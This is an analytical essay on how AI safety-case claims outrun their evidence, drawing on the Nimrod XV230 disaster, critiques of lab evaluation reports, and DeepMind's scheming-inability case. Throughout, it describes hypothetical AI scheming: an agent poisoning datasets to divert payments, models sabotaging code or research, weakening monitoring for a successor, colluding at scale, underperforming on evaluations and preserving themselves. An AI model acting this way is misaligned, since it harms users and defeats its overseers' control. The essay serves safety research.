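The UK Ministry of Defence recommends argument diagrams because long prose hides assumptions, but diagrams can hide them too. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, warned about this in a 2008 article that the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* summarises. In one of Kelly's examples, a box in a diagram contains the claim that "all identified Hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and points to the project's hazard log as evidence. The diagram looks finished, but the actual hazard-by-hazard argument may be much less tidy. The claim also covers only identified hazards, and a reader in a hurry will probably remember it as covering all hazards.

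The DeepMind paper is an AI example. Its abstract limits the claim to scheming, but its diagram leaves out that limit. A box in a diagram fits about one short sentence, and qualifiers are the easiest thing to cut. Kelly adds that complicated, colourful diagrams tend to make authors and readers overconfident.

Templates cause a related problem. Nobody can assess "AI model X in deployment Y could not cause severe harm" until someone fills in X and Y, so it is not yet a claim. Leaving the placeholders out, as DeepMind did in its overview diagram, only makes the sentence broader. There seems to be no public example of a developer releasing a model based on a safety case that still had blanks in it.

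The usual complaint in older industries is that people fill in templates without thinking. Kelly thinks organisations should worry when every safety case in a field starts to look the same, because the authors may be forcing new issues into a structure that a regulator has accepted before. An old structure comes with an old list of hazards, so an author may complete every box and still miss whatever is new about the system.

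### Starting from the test

An author can begin with the claim and ask what evidence it needs, or begin with the evidence and ask what claim it supports. The second approach is sound as long as the claim goes no further than the evidence. Kelly describes how this fails in an "apologetic safety case". The authors start work after the design is final, when changing it would cost too much, and gather whatever evidence they can find for a conclusion they already have to reach. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, similarly criticizes AI companies, which often test their systems on narrow tasks and then make sweeping claims.

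In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman examined this step in detail in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Stein-Perlman read the reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published on their tests for dangerous capabilities, and asked whether the results justified the companies' conclusions about biological and cyber threats.

| Developer and threat | Conclusion | Support that Stein-Perlman found |
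|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological | Models are close to the high-risk threshold but not over it | Four tests; o3 did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the rest |
| DeepMind, biological | Gemini 2.5 Pro does not consistently help with the key bottleneck stages | Results from six multiple-choice tests, with no human comparison |
| Anthropic, biological | Claude Sonnet 4 is below the thresholds of concern | Many results, but little explanation of what the thresholds mean |
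| OpenAI, cyber | Models do not succeed often enough at professional-level hacking challenges | One system scored 70% on them; no score named that would count as dangerous |
| DeepMind, cyber | No dangerous capabilities | Scores low enough to suggest this, but no stated thresholds |
| Anthropic, cyber | Dangerous capabilities ruled out | Claude Opus 4 solved 2 of 4 network challenges; results on a second key set described only as better than an earlier model's |

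The companies published a measurement and a conclusion in each case but mostly left out the reasoning that would connect them. Without that reasoning, a reader can't tell what result would have changed the company's conclusion. Stein-Perlman thought only DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest safety without further explanation.

This is one critic's reading, with no scoring scheme and no overall count. It can show a mismatch between what the companies published and what they concluded, but the companies may have had better reasons that they didn't publish, and Stein-Perlman allows that some of their odd-looking choices may be justified. The models are also several generations old, and the companies may explain their conclusions better today.

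A test can also be narrower than the claim because of how the company ran it. "The model cannot do this" covers every way people might use the model, while a test covers one setup, with certain tools and a certain number of attempts. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. Stein-Perlman's examples include a set of cyber tests on which Meta's model scored 5% until outside researchers got 100% with better elicitation. DeepMind once changed a score on a test of AI research ability from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by giving the model several attempts. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* raises the same doubt about Anthropic's claim that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software tasks of two to eight hours.

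Stein-Perlman calls the elicitation examples in the June article "cherry-picked", so they don't show how large the error usually is. The Meta example is still useful because Stein-Perlman thinks the model lacked dangerous cyber capabilities, which would make Meta's conclusion right even though its argument was wrong.

The more systematic studies measure what evaluation reports disclose. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports on chemical and biological tests with STREAM, a framework for what such reports should contain, and calls for more transparency where reporting is still limited. *Audit Cards* (2025) finds that most of the evaluation reports it examined omit the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and how much access they had to the model. A report could disclose all of this and still end in a conclusion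 that its tests don't support. Nobody seems to have published a count of such reports.

### Words that widen

Some claims are too broad because of a single word. "Severe" had no definition in the DeepMind paper, so the reviewers had to supply one. "Safe" is harder to define because its meaning has been changing.

Fearnley and Habli (2025) trace the change in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual widening of ideas related to harm, such as bullying and trauma. A concept creeps horizontally when people apply it to new kinds of things, and vertically when they apply it to milder ones. Bullying, for example, once meant repeated and intentional aggression by a more powerful child, but came to include the behaviour of adults at work and acts that were neither repeated nor intentional.

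Fearnley and Habli start from a common definition in safety science, in which a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that in AI the word "safety" has spread horizontally to systemic injustice and existential risk, and vertically to less severe harms such as effects on mental wellbeing. They don't say whether this is progress. They attribute the spread partly to the technology itself, because AI systems can do kinds of harm that a railway signal cannot.

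Suppose a developer tests whether a chatbot gives instructions for making weapons, finds that it doesn't, and announces that the chatbot is safe. A reader who worries about lonely teenagers becoming dependent on chatbots may think "safe" covers that too. The developer's argument hasn't changed, but this reader takes the claim to include a risk that nobody tested. The same thing can happen over time if a claim is still in use after readers have come to expect more from the word "safe".

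Going back to the old definition wouldn't fully solve this, because even in safety science, as Fearnley and Habli explain, whether a risk is acceptable depends on the industry, the application and people's values. So an author who writes "safe" has left out both the kinds of harm and the amount of risk.

Ambiguity is also hard to notice because each reader already has a meaning in mind. Of the 45 fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues counted, 10 were misuses of language. In the first EUROCONTROL case, the reviewers each found two ambiguities, but not the same two.

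### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, entered a bay further back in the aircraft, and ignited on a hot-air duct. The Military Aviation Authority stresses that the valve and duct involved were both working as designed. The design itself was dangerous, and a safety case should have identified that.

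BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, a Ministry of Defence project team completed the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years, ended in March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The safety case concluded that the aircraft was safe, but it was not, as Haddon-Cave (2017) later told an audience of nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*.

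According to the review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards in the underlying analysis "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added. The fire hazard from the hot-air duct, number H73, was in both. For many of the unfinished hazards, the company had written only a vague recommendation for further work.

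This information did not reach the people who had to act on it. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unfinished. QinetiQ signed the work off without reading any of the reports. The project team did not read them carefully either, and later classed H73 as "Tolerable".

Several statements about the area of the fire were also untrue, as the Military Aviation Authority's manual sets out:

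- The safety case relied on a fire detection and suppression system in that part of the aircraft. There wasn't one.
- Its authors wrote that the duct was in use only while the engines were starting, but crews routinely used it throughout a flight.
- They counted on insulation to keep the ducting cool, but the insulation had gaps and some parts had none.
- They put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. The review records 30 such leaks a year in 1988.

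The open hazards are a scope gap of the kind described earlier. A claim that an aircraft is safe covers every hazard, but the analysis was finished for at most 60% of them at the handover. The untrue statements are a more basic failure. Narrowing the headline claim would not have fixed them, because even the claim that this one bay was protected against fire would have been false. Nimrod is therefore good evidence that a reassuring conclusion can badly mislead people, but weaker evidence that the breadth of the conclusion caused the accident.

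Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. If everyone involved already believes a system is safe, writing its safety case becomes paperwork. The review also criticises ten individuals: three at BAE Systems, three in the project team, two at QinetiQ and two former heads of the Defence Logistics Organisation, which supported the ministry's in-service equipment. That organisation had been ordered to cut its costs by 20% in five years. *XV230 Chapter 13*, the review's account of those years, describes resources shrinking while demands on the fleet grew.

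In the review's judgement, a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. Nobody can prove that, but it is plausible. Crews had already seen fuel escape from the same valve during refuelling, and a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress.

### Belief and reward

"Safe anyway" is an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Leveson (2014) argues in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a message to a system safety mailing list, that this bias produces incorrect safety cases and affects reviewers as much as authors. Her impression was that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect, but she gives no count.

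Other specialists take the objection seriously, including some who defend safety cases. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that producing a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins dismiss some criticisms of safety cases as based on false premises, but they consider this one credible. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Leveson's criticisms echo the main problems Haddon-Cave found.

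The bias affects the scope of a claim because an author looking for support will find it along the pathways already under study. Each new result makes the whole case feel stronger, but nothing in that process draws attention to a pathway that nobody has studied. Haddon-Cave complains, in a list that the Military Aviation Authority reproduces, that authors argue that a platform is safe when they should be asking what might make it unsafe.

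Authors may also benefit from making a strong top-level claim. Haddon-Cave found that safety cases tended to reach the conclusion the customer or designer wanted, and that consultants often padded them to justify their invoices. BAE Systems deliberately didn't mention the open hazards, so bias alone can't explain the omission. AI developers have an interest in concluding that a model is fit to release, and they often run the tests and interpret the results themselves. Most of the reports that *Audit Cards* examined don't mention conflicts of interest, so outsiders usually have little evidence of how much that interest shaped the conclusion.

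An honest author with a blind spot may only need a colleague willing to argue the other side. Overstatement is harder to correct when the author profits from it, because the check has to come from someone who doesn't share the profit and who will actually read the case. The Nimrod project's independent adviser was supposed to be that person.

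## Narrowing the claim to the mechanism argued

Even an independent adviser who reads the whole safety case needs a claim definite enough to check. The easiest way to provide one is to narrow the top-level claim to what the author has argued. A developer who has studied scheming would then claim only that the model will not cause harm by scheming, and would make no claim about misuse or mistakes.

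Naming the mechanism settles what would refute the claim. If DeepMind's headline had been about scheming, both sides could have agreed that a deliberately concealed bad update would be a counter-example and that the accidental CrowdStrike outage was not. Other people can also reuse a narrow result. "This model cannot help a novice find flaws in a power grid's software" can become one branch of a larger safety case, whereas "this model is safe" can only be the top-level claim. A reader who sees one mechanism in the headline also knows that the others need separate attention.

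A narrow claim may also be the only one a developer can honestly make for now. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) judged that an argument covering every potential risk over a system's whole life did not seem feasible for a frontier model. If that is still true, a developer who insists on a broad top-level claim will have to publish an unsupported one.

### Rewriting the DeepMind claim

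DeepMind's headline, "AI model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", omits almost everything that a complete claim should specify. An author can add the missing specifics one at a time. Some of the specifics here are only illustrative, because DeepMind has not published its oversight arrangements in any detail.

The first step is to define the harm. The reviewers' threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties is adequate if "thousands" is set at 1,000. (Their appendix words the death criterion better than their main text, where "100–1000 deaths" would, read literally, exclude an incident that killed 5,000 people.) With a threshold, nobody has to argue about whether the CrowdStrike outage was severe. But the claim still covers every route to such an incident, and the threshold may miss some harms that matter. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024),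 in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, treat a significant delay to AI safety research as an unacceptable outcome. Nobody could count the deaths from such a delay when it happened, so an author who worries about it has to name it in the claim.

The most important change is to name the mechanism by replacing "even if it was misaligned" with "by scheming". This removes misuse, accidents and reward hacking from the claim, which answers most of the reviewers' objection that the headline is too broad. "Scheming" needs a definition because writers have used it differently. Balesni and colleagues use it for a system that is misaligned, covert and strategic, and that may start scheming at any time, including after deployment. Some earlier writers used it only for a strategy that a model follows during training, and a claim in that sense would cover much less.

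Even "by scheming" is probably too broad for DeepMind's argument, which covers three threats: sabotage of code, of research and of decisions. Balesni and colleagues list seven scenarios, including a model that sways elections, one that develops a pathogen and one that sabotages military systems, and they call the list incomplete. To match the argument, the claim has to be about scheming to sabotage code, research or decisions. This still leaves borderline cases and the doubts about the argument itself, such as whether sabotage requires top human-level stealth. In one borderline case, a person secretly trains a model to insert vulnerabilities into code. Balesni and colleagues do not count the result as scheming, but they think a comprehensive safety case should address it.

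The narrowed claim replaces "AI model" with "the tested version of Gemini 2.5 Pro". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a deployed AI agent as eleven components, including memory, access controls and safety monitors, and concludes that DeepMind's evaluations tested only the language model at the centre. Most of the situational awareness tests also ran in a single session, so they provide little evidence about a model that accumulates knowledge over weeks. The claim should therefore specify that the model has no memory between sessions. This leaves open whether the results carry over to a model with memory, so if DeepMind's engineers give the model one, the claim doesn't apply to the system they are using.

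The next part of the claim to narrow is the setting. Buhl and colleagues note that deployment varies in type and degree, from access through a developer's own interface to publishing the model's weights. Here the claim can cover only internal use at Google DeepMind, on condition that a person reviews all the model's work before anyone relies on it. One of DeepMind's own defeaters was that commercial pressure might weaken the oversight of AI. The reviewers suggest limiting the claim to an environment with specified oversight, so that the claim lapses if the company drops the oversight. That turns a prediction about the company's behaviour into a condition that someone can check. It doesn't settle whether the oversight works. In DeepMind's own tests of decision sabotage, the reviewers report, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. Restricting use to DeepMind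 also helps only if good security separates its systems from the rest of Google's.

DeepMind's paper sets a period of four months, during which its authors expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors too. The claim now names one version, so it no longer covers those successors. A time limit stops people from relying on the claim years later, but a change to the system can make a safety case out of date in its second week. The reviewers therefore ask for triggers as well as dates, such as a model update, a jump in capability or a wider deployment. They have particular reason to worry here because situational awareness and planning make a model more useful, so its developer will be working to improve some of the abilities whose absence the argument relies on. The period should also limit when the model acts, not when the harm appears, because in one of the reviewers' pathways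 a model weakens the company's monitoring and a successor exploits the weakness months or years later.

"Could not" is also too strong, because a few tests cannot show that something is impossible, and the reviewers judged DeepMind's tests to be weak evidence about real deployment. The tests support about as much as "would be unlikely to", and even that is a judgement with no figure behind it. The claim is that scheming would probably fail. Saying that the model is unlikely to *scheme* would be a claim about its aims, which an inability argument is meant to avoid. The new wording removes the suggestion of proof, but it leaves open how unlikely the harm is and whether the model underperformed on purpose.

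The whole claim now reads:

> Over the next four months of internal use by Google DeepMind staff, with no memory between sessions and human review of all its work, the tested version of Gemini 2.5 Pro would be unlikely to cause a single incident with more than $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or 1,000 casualties by scheming to sabotage code, research or decisions.

This is five times as long as the original and will not fit in a box on a diagram. Goal Structuring Notation has a separate element for context, which could hold the dates, the version and the oversight. The mechanism should stay in the box, because a reader who misses it will misunderstand the claim more than one who misses the date.

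### Two early sketches

Balesni and colleagues restrict their report to catastrophic harm from scheming and explicitly exclude misuse. Their worked example is an imaginary agent inside an AI company that builds datasets for training other models. The agent might poison a dataset for invoice-processing software so that customers' payments go to a cryptocurrency wallet the agent controls. Two inability arguments fail because the model turns out to be capable of scheming and, in a simulation, carries out the attack about half the time. The imaginary developer therefore relies mainly on safeguards.

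The top-level claim of this example is that deploying the agent poses no unacceptable risk during the one year it is in use. This is much broader than the report's title because it isn't limited to one mechanism. It covers misuse, mistakes and every other way the deployment could go wrong. The outline divides the risk into separate threats, and Balesni and colleagues say that they address only one of them, data poisoning. This makes the gap visible, unlike the one in DeepMind's diagram. But even their subclaim, that data poisoning due to the deployment is unlikely, is a little too broad, because an employee could use the agent to poison a dataset and the argument covers only an agent that does so for its own ends.

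Balesni and colleagues give no explicit reason for the one-year limit, but it makes more sense as protection against changing success and detection rates than as a way to keep their risk estimate down. In their example, each attack has roughly a 0.75% chance of success and a 98.5% chance of getting the agent caught and shut down, so an agent that keeps trying will almost always be caught before it succeeds. A second year would add little risk if those rates stayed the same. They assume that the agent's capabilities will not grow significantly during deployment and that the safeguards will stay effective, but they also expect human reviewers to become less vigilant and attackers to find new methods. A developer who used the template would have to explain why a year is the right length.

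Goemans and colleagues handle the broad claim better. Their template is for arguing that a model lacks the capabilities to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Their diagram places this claim below the claim that the system is safe overall and beside claims about other dangers, such as biological weapons and loss of control. They mark all of these other claims as out of scope, so readers can see the complete safety case and how little of it the template supplies.

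They work through one scenario in detail: whether the model could raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. Besides the other risk domains, the template omits or only sketches several things:

- The deployment setting. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer cannot effectively withdraw a model after publishing its weights, so such a release would need a more future-proof argument.
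- New kinds of cyberattack. The template leaves these to monitoring and an emergency shutdown, which are safeguards and not evidence of inability.
- Scale. The template measures whether a model makes attackers more skilled. A model that taught a competent criminal nothing could still help that criminal attack a thousand targets instead of ten.
- AI systems that carry out attacks on their own.
- Degrees of confidence. The template treats each claim as simply true once its author has supported it.

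The omissions about scale and autonomous attacks matter most because a claim of "no unacceptable cyber risk" covers both. Narrowing the claim from all risks to cyber risk brought it closer to what the argument supports, but it is still too broad.

Both papers are early sketches. Balesni and colleagues leave out the evidence their example would need and describe many of its assumptions as open research problems, while Goemans and colleagues call their template a proof of concept. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a summary by the UK government body that helped write the template, adds that a full case would also cover matters such as the developer's safety culture and staff training. The institute invited organisations to try such templates on real systems. DeepMind's stealth paper did something close to that the following year. It reached conclusions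 about named models, but it did not mark the broad claim as out of scope. The RobotCorp case of 2026, by contrast, shows the branches that its inventors left to others.

Inability arguments may not last long. The AI Security Institute thinks the template works for systems with low enough capabilities, but that confidence in it should fall as test results approach the danger thresholds. Balesni and colleagues imagined an agent that could do six to eight hours of a research engineer's work, a level they expected by early 2026, and both inability arguments failed for it. The argument for such an agent depends on safeguards, so a narrow claim has to name them as well as the mechanism.

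### Objections to narrowing

An author can make a claim more certain by narrowing it, but a claim that is too narrow doesn't help anyone decide whether to deploy the model. An example is "This version did not sabotage anything in these five tests." To avoid this, the author can start from the deployment decision and check that every condition in the claim should hold in the deployment the developer is planning. By that standard, the rewritten Gemini claim may already be too narrow, because engineers may well want a model with memory. The reviewers suggest fixing the mismatch between the tested model and the deployed agent by either testing the whole agent or restricting the claim to what DeepMind tested. Both make the claim match the evidence, but only testing the whole agent would give DeepMind evidence about the system it uses. Even a useful narrow claim may not be enough to justify deployment.

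A cynical author could narrow the claim after a bad result. Suppose a model turns out to be good at sabotaging code, and its developer deletes "code" from "code, research or decisions". The new claim may be true, but the risk is reduced only if the developer also stops using the model to write code. Otherwise, the developer has only stopped mentioning the risk. In Balesni and colleagues' example, when the simulated attack succeeds half the time, the imaginary developer adds safeguards and tests them rather than redefining the attack.

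Outsiders can't tell these cases apart unless the developer keeps earlier versions of the claim and the results that led to each change. It also helps if the developer states in advance what evidence would overturn the conclusion, as the reviewers recommend. Neither practice would catch a developer who chose a convenient scope from the start. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to pick tasks that a model does badly on, and a developer could pick a mechanism for the same reason.

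Readers may also take away the broad claim however narrowly the author words it. A journalist or a busy executive may well shorten "unlikely to cause severe harm by scheming" to "unlikely to cause severe harm". Calling the document a "safety case" for a model adds to the problem, since the name suggests a verdict on the whole system. An author can put the mechanism in the title and the exclusions next to the claim, but some people will still read carelessly. That is a weak reason to use the broad wording, which would make the shortened quote accurate and leave the developer nothing to correct.

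### Reporting a limit and hiding one

A developer can make a narrow claim that is true and still be dishonest, if the claim hides the most important thing the developer knows. Suppose two developers both claim that their model is unlikely to cause severe harm by scheming. The first has not studied misuse and says so beside the claim, which is honest. The second has studied misuse and found that its model gives attackers real help, but publishes only the result about scheming.

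A list of exclusions makes this kind of concealment harder, because the second developer would have to lie or leave a conspicuous blank. For each exclusion, the list should contain:

- a concrete description, such as "an engineer gives the agent production credentials by mistake", and not just "other risks";
- the reason for leaving it out, which might be that nobody has studied it, that the results were unclear or bad, or that another document covers it;
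- any results so far, especially bad ones;
- whether it could happen in the planned deployment;
- the person or team responsible for dealing with it.

The list should also include the changes that would void the claim. If the developer is withholding evidence for security or commercial reasons, the reviewers recommend saying that the evidence exists and how the argument uses it. All of this should go directly under the top-level claim, since few readers will look for it in an appendix.

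A list for the rewritten Gemini claim might begin with the entries below, most of which come from *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. "The framework" means the September 2025 version of DeepMind's safety framework, which the reviewers used.

| Exclusion | Why it matters | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deliberately misuses the model | This needs no scheming | The framework assesses misuse separately |
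| An engineer gives a coding agent too much access | A bad configuration change could pass review and cause a widespread Google Cloud outage | The framework does not cover mistakes |
| A person and a scheming model both contribute to the harm | Separate tests for misuse and misalignment could miss it | The framework does not cover combinations |
| Many copies of the model act together | Their combined permissions could approach those of a network administrator | The reviewers want DeepMind to evaluate this as use grows |
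| The model misbehaves during further training | Training could teach it to acquire resources or preserve itself | DeepMind has not stated whether this is in scope |
| The model has memory between sessions | It could learn about its situation gradually | The tests mostly cover single sessions |
| Sabotage delays safety research without causing an incident | The harm threshold counts only single incidents | The new claim does not cover it |

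The reviewers consider the engineer's mistake moderately plausible without further safeguards, and think it could happen even if DeepMind is right that the model lacks both stealth and situational awareness. If the mistake caused an outage, the rewritten claim would still be true.

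## Extending the argument until it supports the broad claim

Learning that the claim was still true would not reassure customers who lost their services in such an outage, or a regulator who had relied on the claim. People outside the company mostly want to know whether a system is safe, whatever the cause of the danger. If the argument is too narrow to establish this, the developer can extend it instead of narrowing the claim.

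The best reason for extending the argument is that a developer releases a whole system, with all its pathways to harm, so somebody has to judge the total risk. If the safety case doesn't, an executive will judge it informally, perhaps by assuming that another team has dealt with the risks the case leaves out. That assumption would have been wrong at DeepMind, whose framework left out mistakes and mixed cases. Several true narrow claims don't establish a broad one until someone has checked for gaps between them.

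In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind's reviewers list possible consequences that include attacks on critical infrastructure, disruption of the financial system and the disabling of AI safety mechanisms. They thought that severe harm could come from mere unreliability as well as from misalignment.

### One block for each pathway

An author can build the larger argument in five steps:

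1. Define the harm, system, setting and period once, at the top, so that every branch uses the same definitions.
2. Split the claim by pathway, with a rule for borderline cases.
3. Give each pathway its own argument block, with its own subclaims and evidence.
4. Add a side-claim that the list of pathways is complete.
5. Add a side-claim that the pathways do not combine into something worse than the blocks allow for.

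For DeepMind's headline claim, the result might look like this:

- The model could not cause severe harm, whether or not it was misaligned.
  - It could not do so by scheming. (DeepMind's existing argument goes here.)
  - It could not do so through other misalignment, such as reward hacking. (Ordinary tests and reviews catch faults that the model isn't hiding.)
  - It could not do so through misuse. (It gives attackers too little help, or safeguards stop them from getting it.)
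  - It could not do so through mistakes, by people or by the model. (Limited permissions and gradual roll-outs keep any one error small.)
  - It could not do so through a combination of a malicious person and a misaligned model. (Neither can supply what the other lacks.)
  - *Side-claim:* every route to severe harm belongs to one of these branches.
  - *Side-claim:* no branch relies on a safeguard or condition that another pathway could remove.

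Two yes-or-no questions help with the first side-claim: does a person intend the harm, and is the model pursuing aims its developer did not intend? If both answers are no, the case is a mistake. If only the first is yes, it is misuse. If only the second is yes, it is scheming if the model hides those aims and other misalignment if it doesn't. If both are yes, it is a combination. Every route to harm gets one of these pairs of answers, so the five branches logically cover every route.

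This moves most of the difficulty into the branches. The "mistakes" branch now has to cover everything that can go wrong without anyone intending it, which is far more than the label suggests. DeepMind has written elsewhere about multi-agent structural risks, which can arise from the way many systems interact even if no single system makes an error. A team that took "mistakes" literally would leave these out. Whether anyone can show that the lists inside the branches are complete is a separate and harder question.

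The second side-claim matters because the team working on each branch will tend to assume that everything outside it is working normally. But a misaligned model might have weakened the developer's monitoring, as in the reviewers' example, or staff who rely too much on AI might have done so.

Suppose, for illustration, that the team on mistakes puts the chance of severe harm at 0.3% with working monitoring and 10% without it. If there is a 5% chance that a scheming model has disabled the monitoring, the actual figure is 0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.8%. Some branch has to include the extra half a percentage point, but none will if the team on scheming counts only the harm that the model does directly. To support the side-claim, an author could list the safeguards that each block relies on, find the ones that several blocks share, and work out what happens to each block when a shared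 safeguard fails.

### Breaking down "won't cause a catastrophe"

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, break a broad claim down differently. They start from the claim that a developer's AI systems "won't cause a catastrophe", meaning that the probability of large-scale devastation during the deployment is below some threshold, such as 0.1%. Their method has six steps:

1. Define the "macrosystem", which is everything the developer is deploying, including models, other software, staff and procedures, and the setting it will operate in.
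2. Replace "catastrophe" with specific unacceptable outcomes, such as a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leaving the company's servers.
3. Justify any assumptions that do not depend on the AI's behaviour, such as that human thieves can't steal the weights unaided.
4. Divide the macrosystem into subsystems, for example an agent and the model that monitors it.
5. Argue that no subsystem is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself.
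6. Argue that subsystems are unlikely to cause one together.

This splits the claim by outcome and then by component, whereas the tree above splits it by cause. The advantage is that "the AI will not develop weapons of mass destruction" covers both a terrorist's request and a scheming model's plan. The list of outcomes must still be complete, however. A list with only stolen weights and weapons would miss an outage like CrowdStrike's.

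Step 5 is harder than it looks because a large developer runs millions of copies of a model. If each copy had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of a million copies would do so is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Clymer and colleagues reject this simple model, partly because developers react to failed attempts. In their example, the developer withdraws all its systems after catching one serious attempt, so a catastrophe happens only if an attempt succeeds before any is caught. If each attempt is independent and has probability *s* of succeeding and *c* of being caught, the probability of a catastrophe is *s* / (*s* + *c*), given that the AI makes any attempts. With the rates from Balesni and colleagues' data-poisoning example, 0.75% and 98.5%, this is just under 0.8%, however many attempts the AI is willing to make.

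Attempts may not be independent, since an AI that fails without being caught can learn from the failure. Clymer and colleagues suggest allowing for this by giving the AI some practice attempts before measuring its success rate. More fundamentally, the calculation covers only attempts. They apply it to AI systems that pursue a catastrophe on their own, and it leaves out mistakes such as an engineer deploying the wrong file.

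Step 6 is their version of the non-interaction side-claim. They describe AI systems that launch many attacks at once so the developer has no time to react, threaten to shut down infrastructure that depends on them, or pool their abilities to do what none could do alone. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its safety training, might also spread from one system to another. They admit that ordinary capability tests become impractical for thousands of systems together. As a partial substitute, they propose measuring how the quality of dangerous research grows as the number of cooperating systems rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000.

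### Inability in any realistic setting

Clymer and colleagues offer four families of argument for the individual blocks and illustrate them with a robber and a diamond. The diamond might be safe because the robber is an infant who can't walk (inability), is in jail (control), or is firmly law-abiding (trustworthiness). The owner might also hire a security service and take its manager's word that the diamond is safe (deference, which for AI means relying on the judgement of a credible AI adviser).

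They require an inability argument to show that the AI couldn't cause the unacceptable outcomes in any setting it could realistically end up in, including unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. The requirement is this strict because someone may steal the model, publish it or remove its safeguards, and an argument that depended on the original setting would then fail. An argument that meets it can support several branches of a broad claim, because a model that can't help build a weapon can't do so for a terrorist or for its own ends.

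To make the argument, a red team, meaning a group that plays the attacker, first lists the strategies that users or the AI might follow. The developer then has to establish five subclaims:

- The red team has designed safe "proxy tasks" that any AI capable of those strategies could do.
- The AI fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is extra training aimed at those tasks.
- Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the AI has.
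- The AI will go on failing the tasks throughout the deployment, even as it learns or as people modify it.
- The red team is about as good at finding dangerous strategies as real attackers and the AI itself.

The last subclaim is a weaker, more realistic completeness claim. Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams will miss some strategies, so they ask for a margin of safety. The AI should also fail much easier versions of the tasks, so that a better strategy or a new tool would probably not make it dangerous.

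DeepMind's argument does not meet this bar, because it relies on ordinary company oversight. That may be acceptable for a model that stays inside one company, but such oversight can't support a broad claim.

Even a perfect inability argument would leave most of the mistakes branch unsupported. Proxy tasks measure how much harm an AI could do if it, or its user, tried, but nobody was trying to cause harm in the Knight Capital and CrowdStrike incidents. Clymer and colleagues also expect inability arguments to fail before AI can automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy, because such a system would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

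### What safety engineers would add

Safety engineers have been making safety arguments about whole systems for decades, and some of them think that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without enough of the method behind it. Feakins and colleagues complain that most AI safety cases begin when the model is finished. The developer tests it, finds nothing dangerous and argues for release. Aircraft are safe to fly, they write, because of engineering decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They want each branch of the argument to cover development, deployment and what happens afterwards.

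DeepMind's reviewers reached a similar conclusion. One of their three counter-cases (structured arguments against deployment) was that testing a product can't justify a high-stakes release without evidence about the organisation and its processes. The two groups share a background in safety engineering, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between unrelated fields would be. But the point applies well to the mistakes branch, where a company's procedures for granting access may matter more than a model's behaviour in any test.

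Feakins and colleagues draw their own tree under the goal "Frontier AI System does not lead to catastrophic impact". One branch covers a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the other covers deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while hiding different ones. Each branch has controls for development, deployment and the period after release. For weapons, for instance, they reason that a developer can't remove all the relevant knowledge from the training data, so it should train the model to refuse, add further guardrails because that training is imperfect, and have a named risk owner decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

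The tree is more thorough than a set of test results, but the paper describes its two hazards as only two of many, and the top-level goal covers all of them. The tree works as an illustration of method, but a developer who copied it and filled in both branches perfectly would still have a scope gap.

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, take on the question of how all the parts fit together. (Habli also co-wrote the Feakins paper.) "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Their argument has four linked modules:

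- an ethical argument, which includes whether the people who bear the risks also get some of the benefits;
- a safety argument for the whole system in its setting;
- a safety argument for any model trained for one specific purpose;
- a safety argument for any general-purpose model that the system uses.

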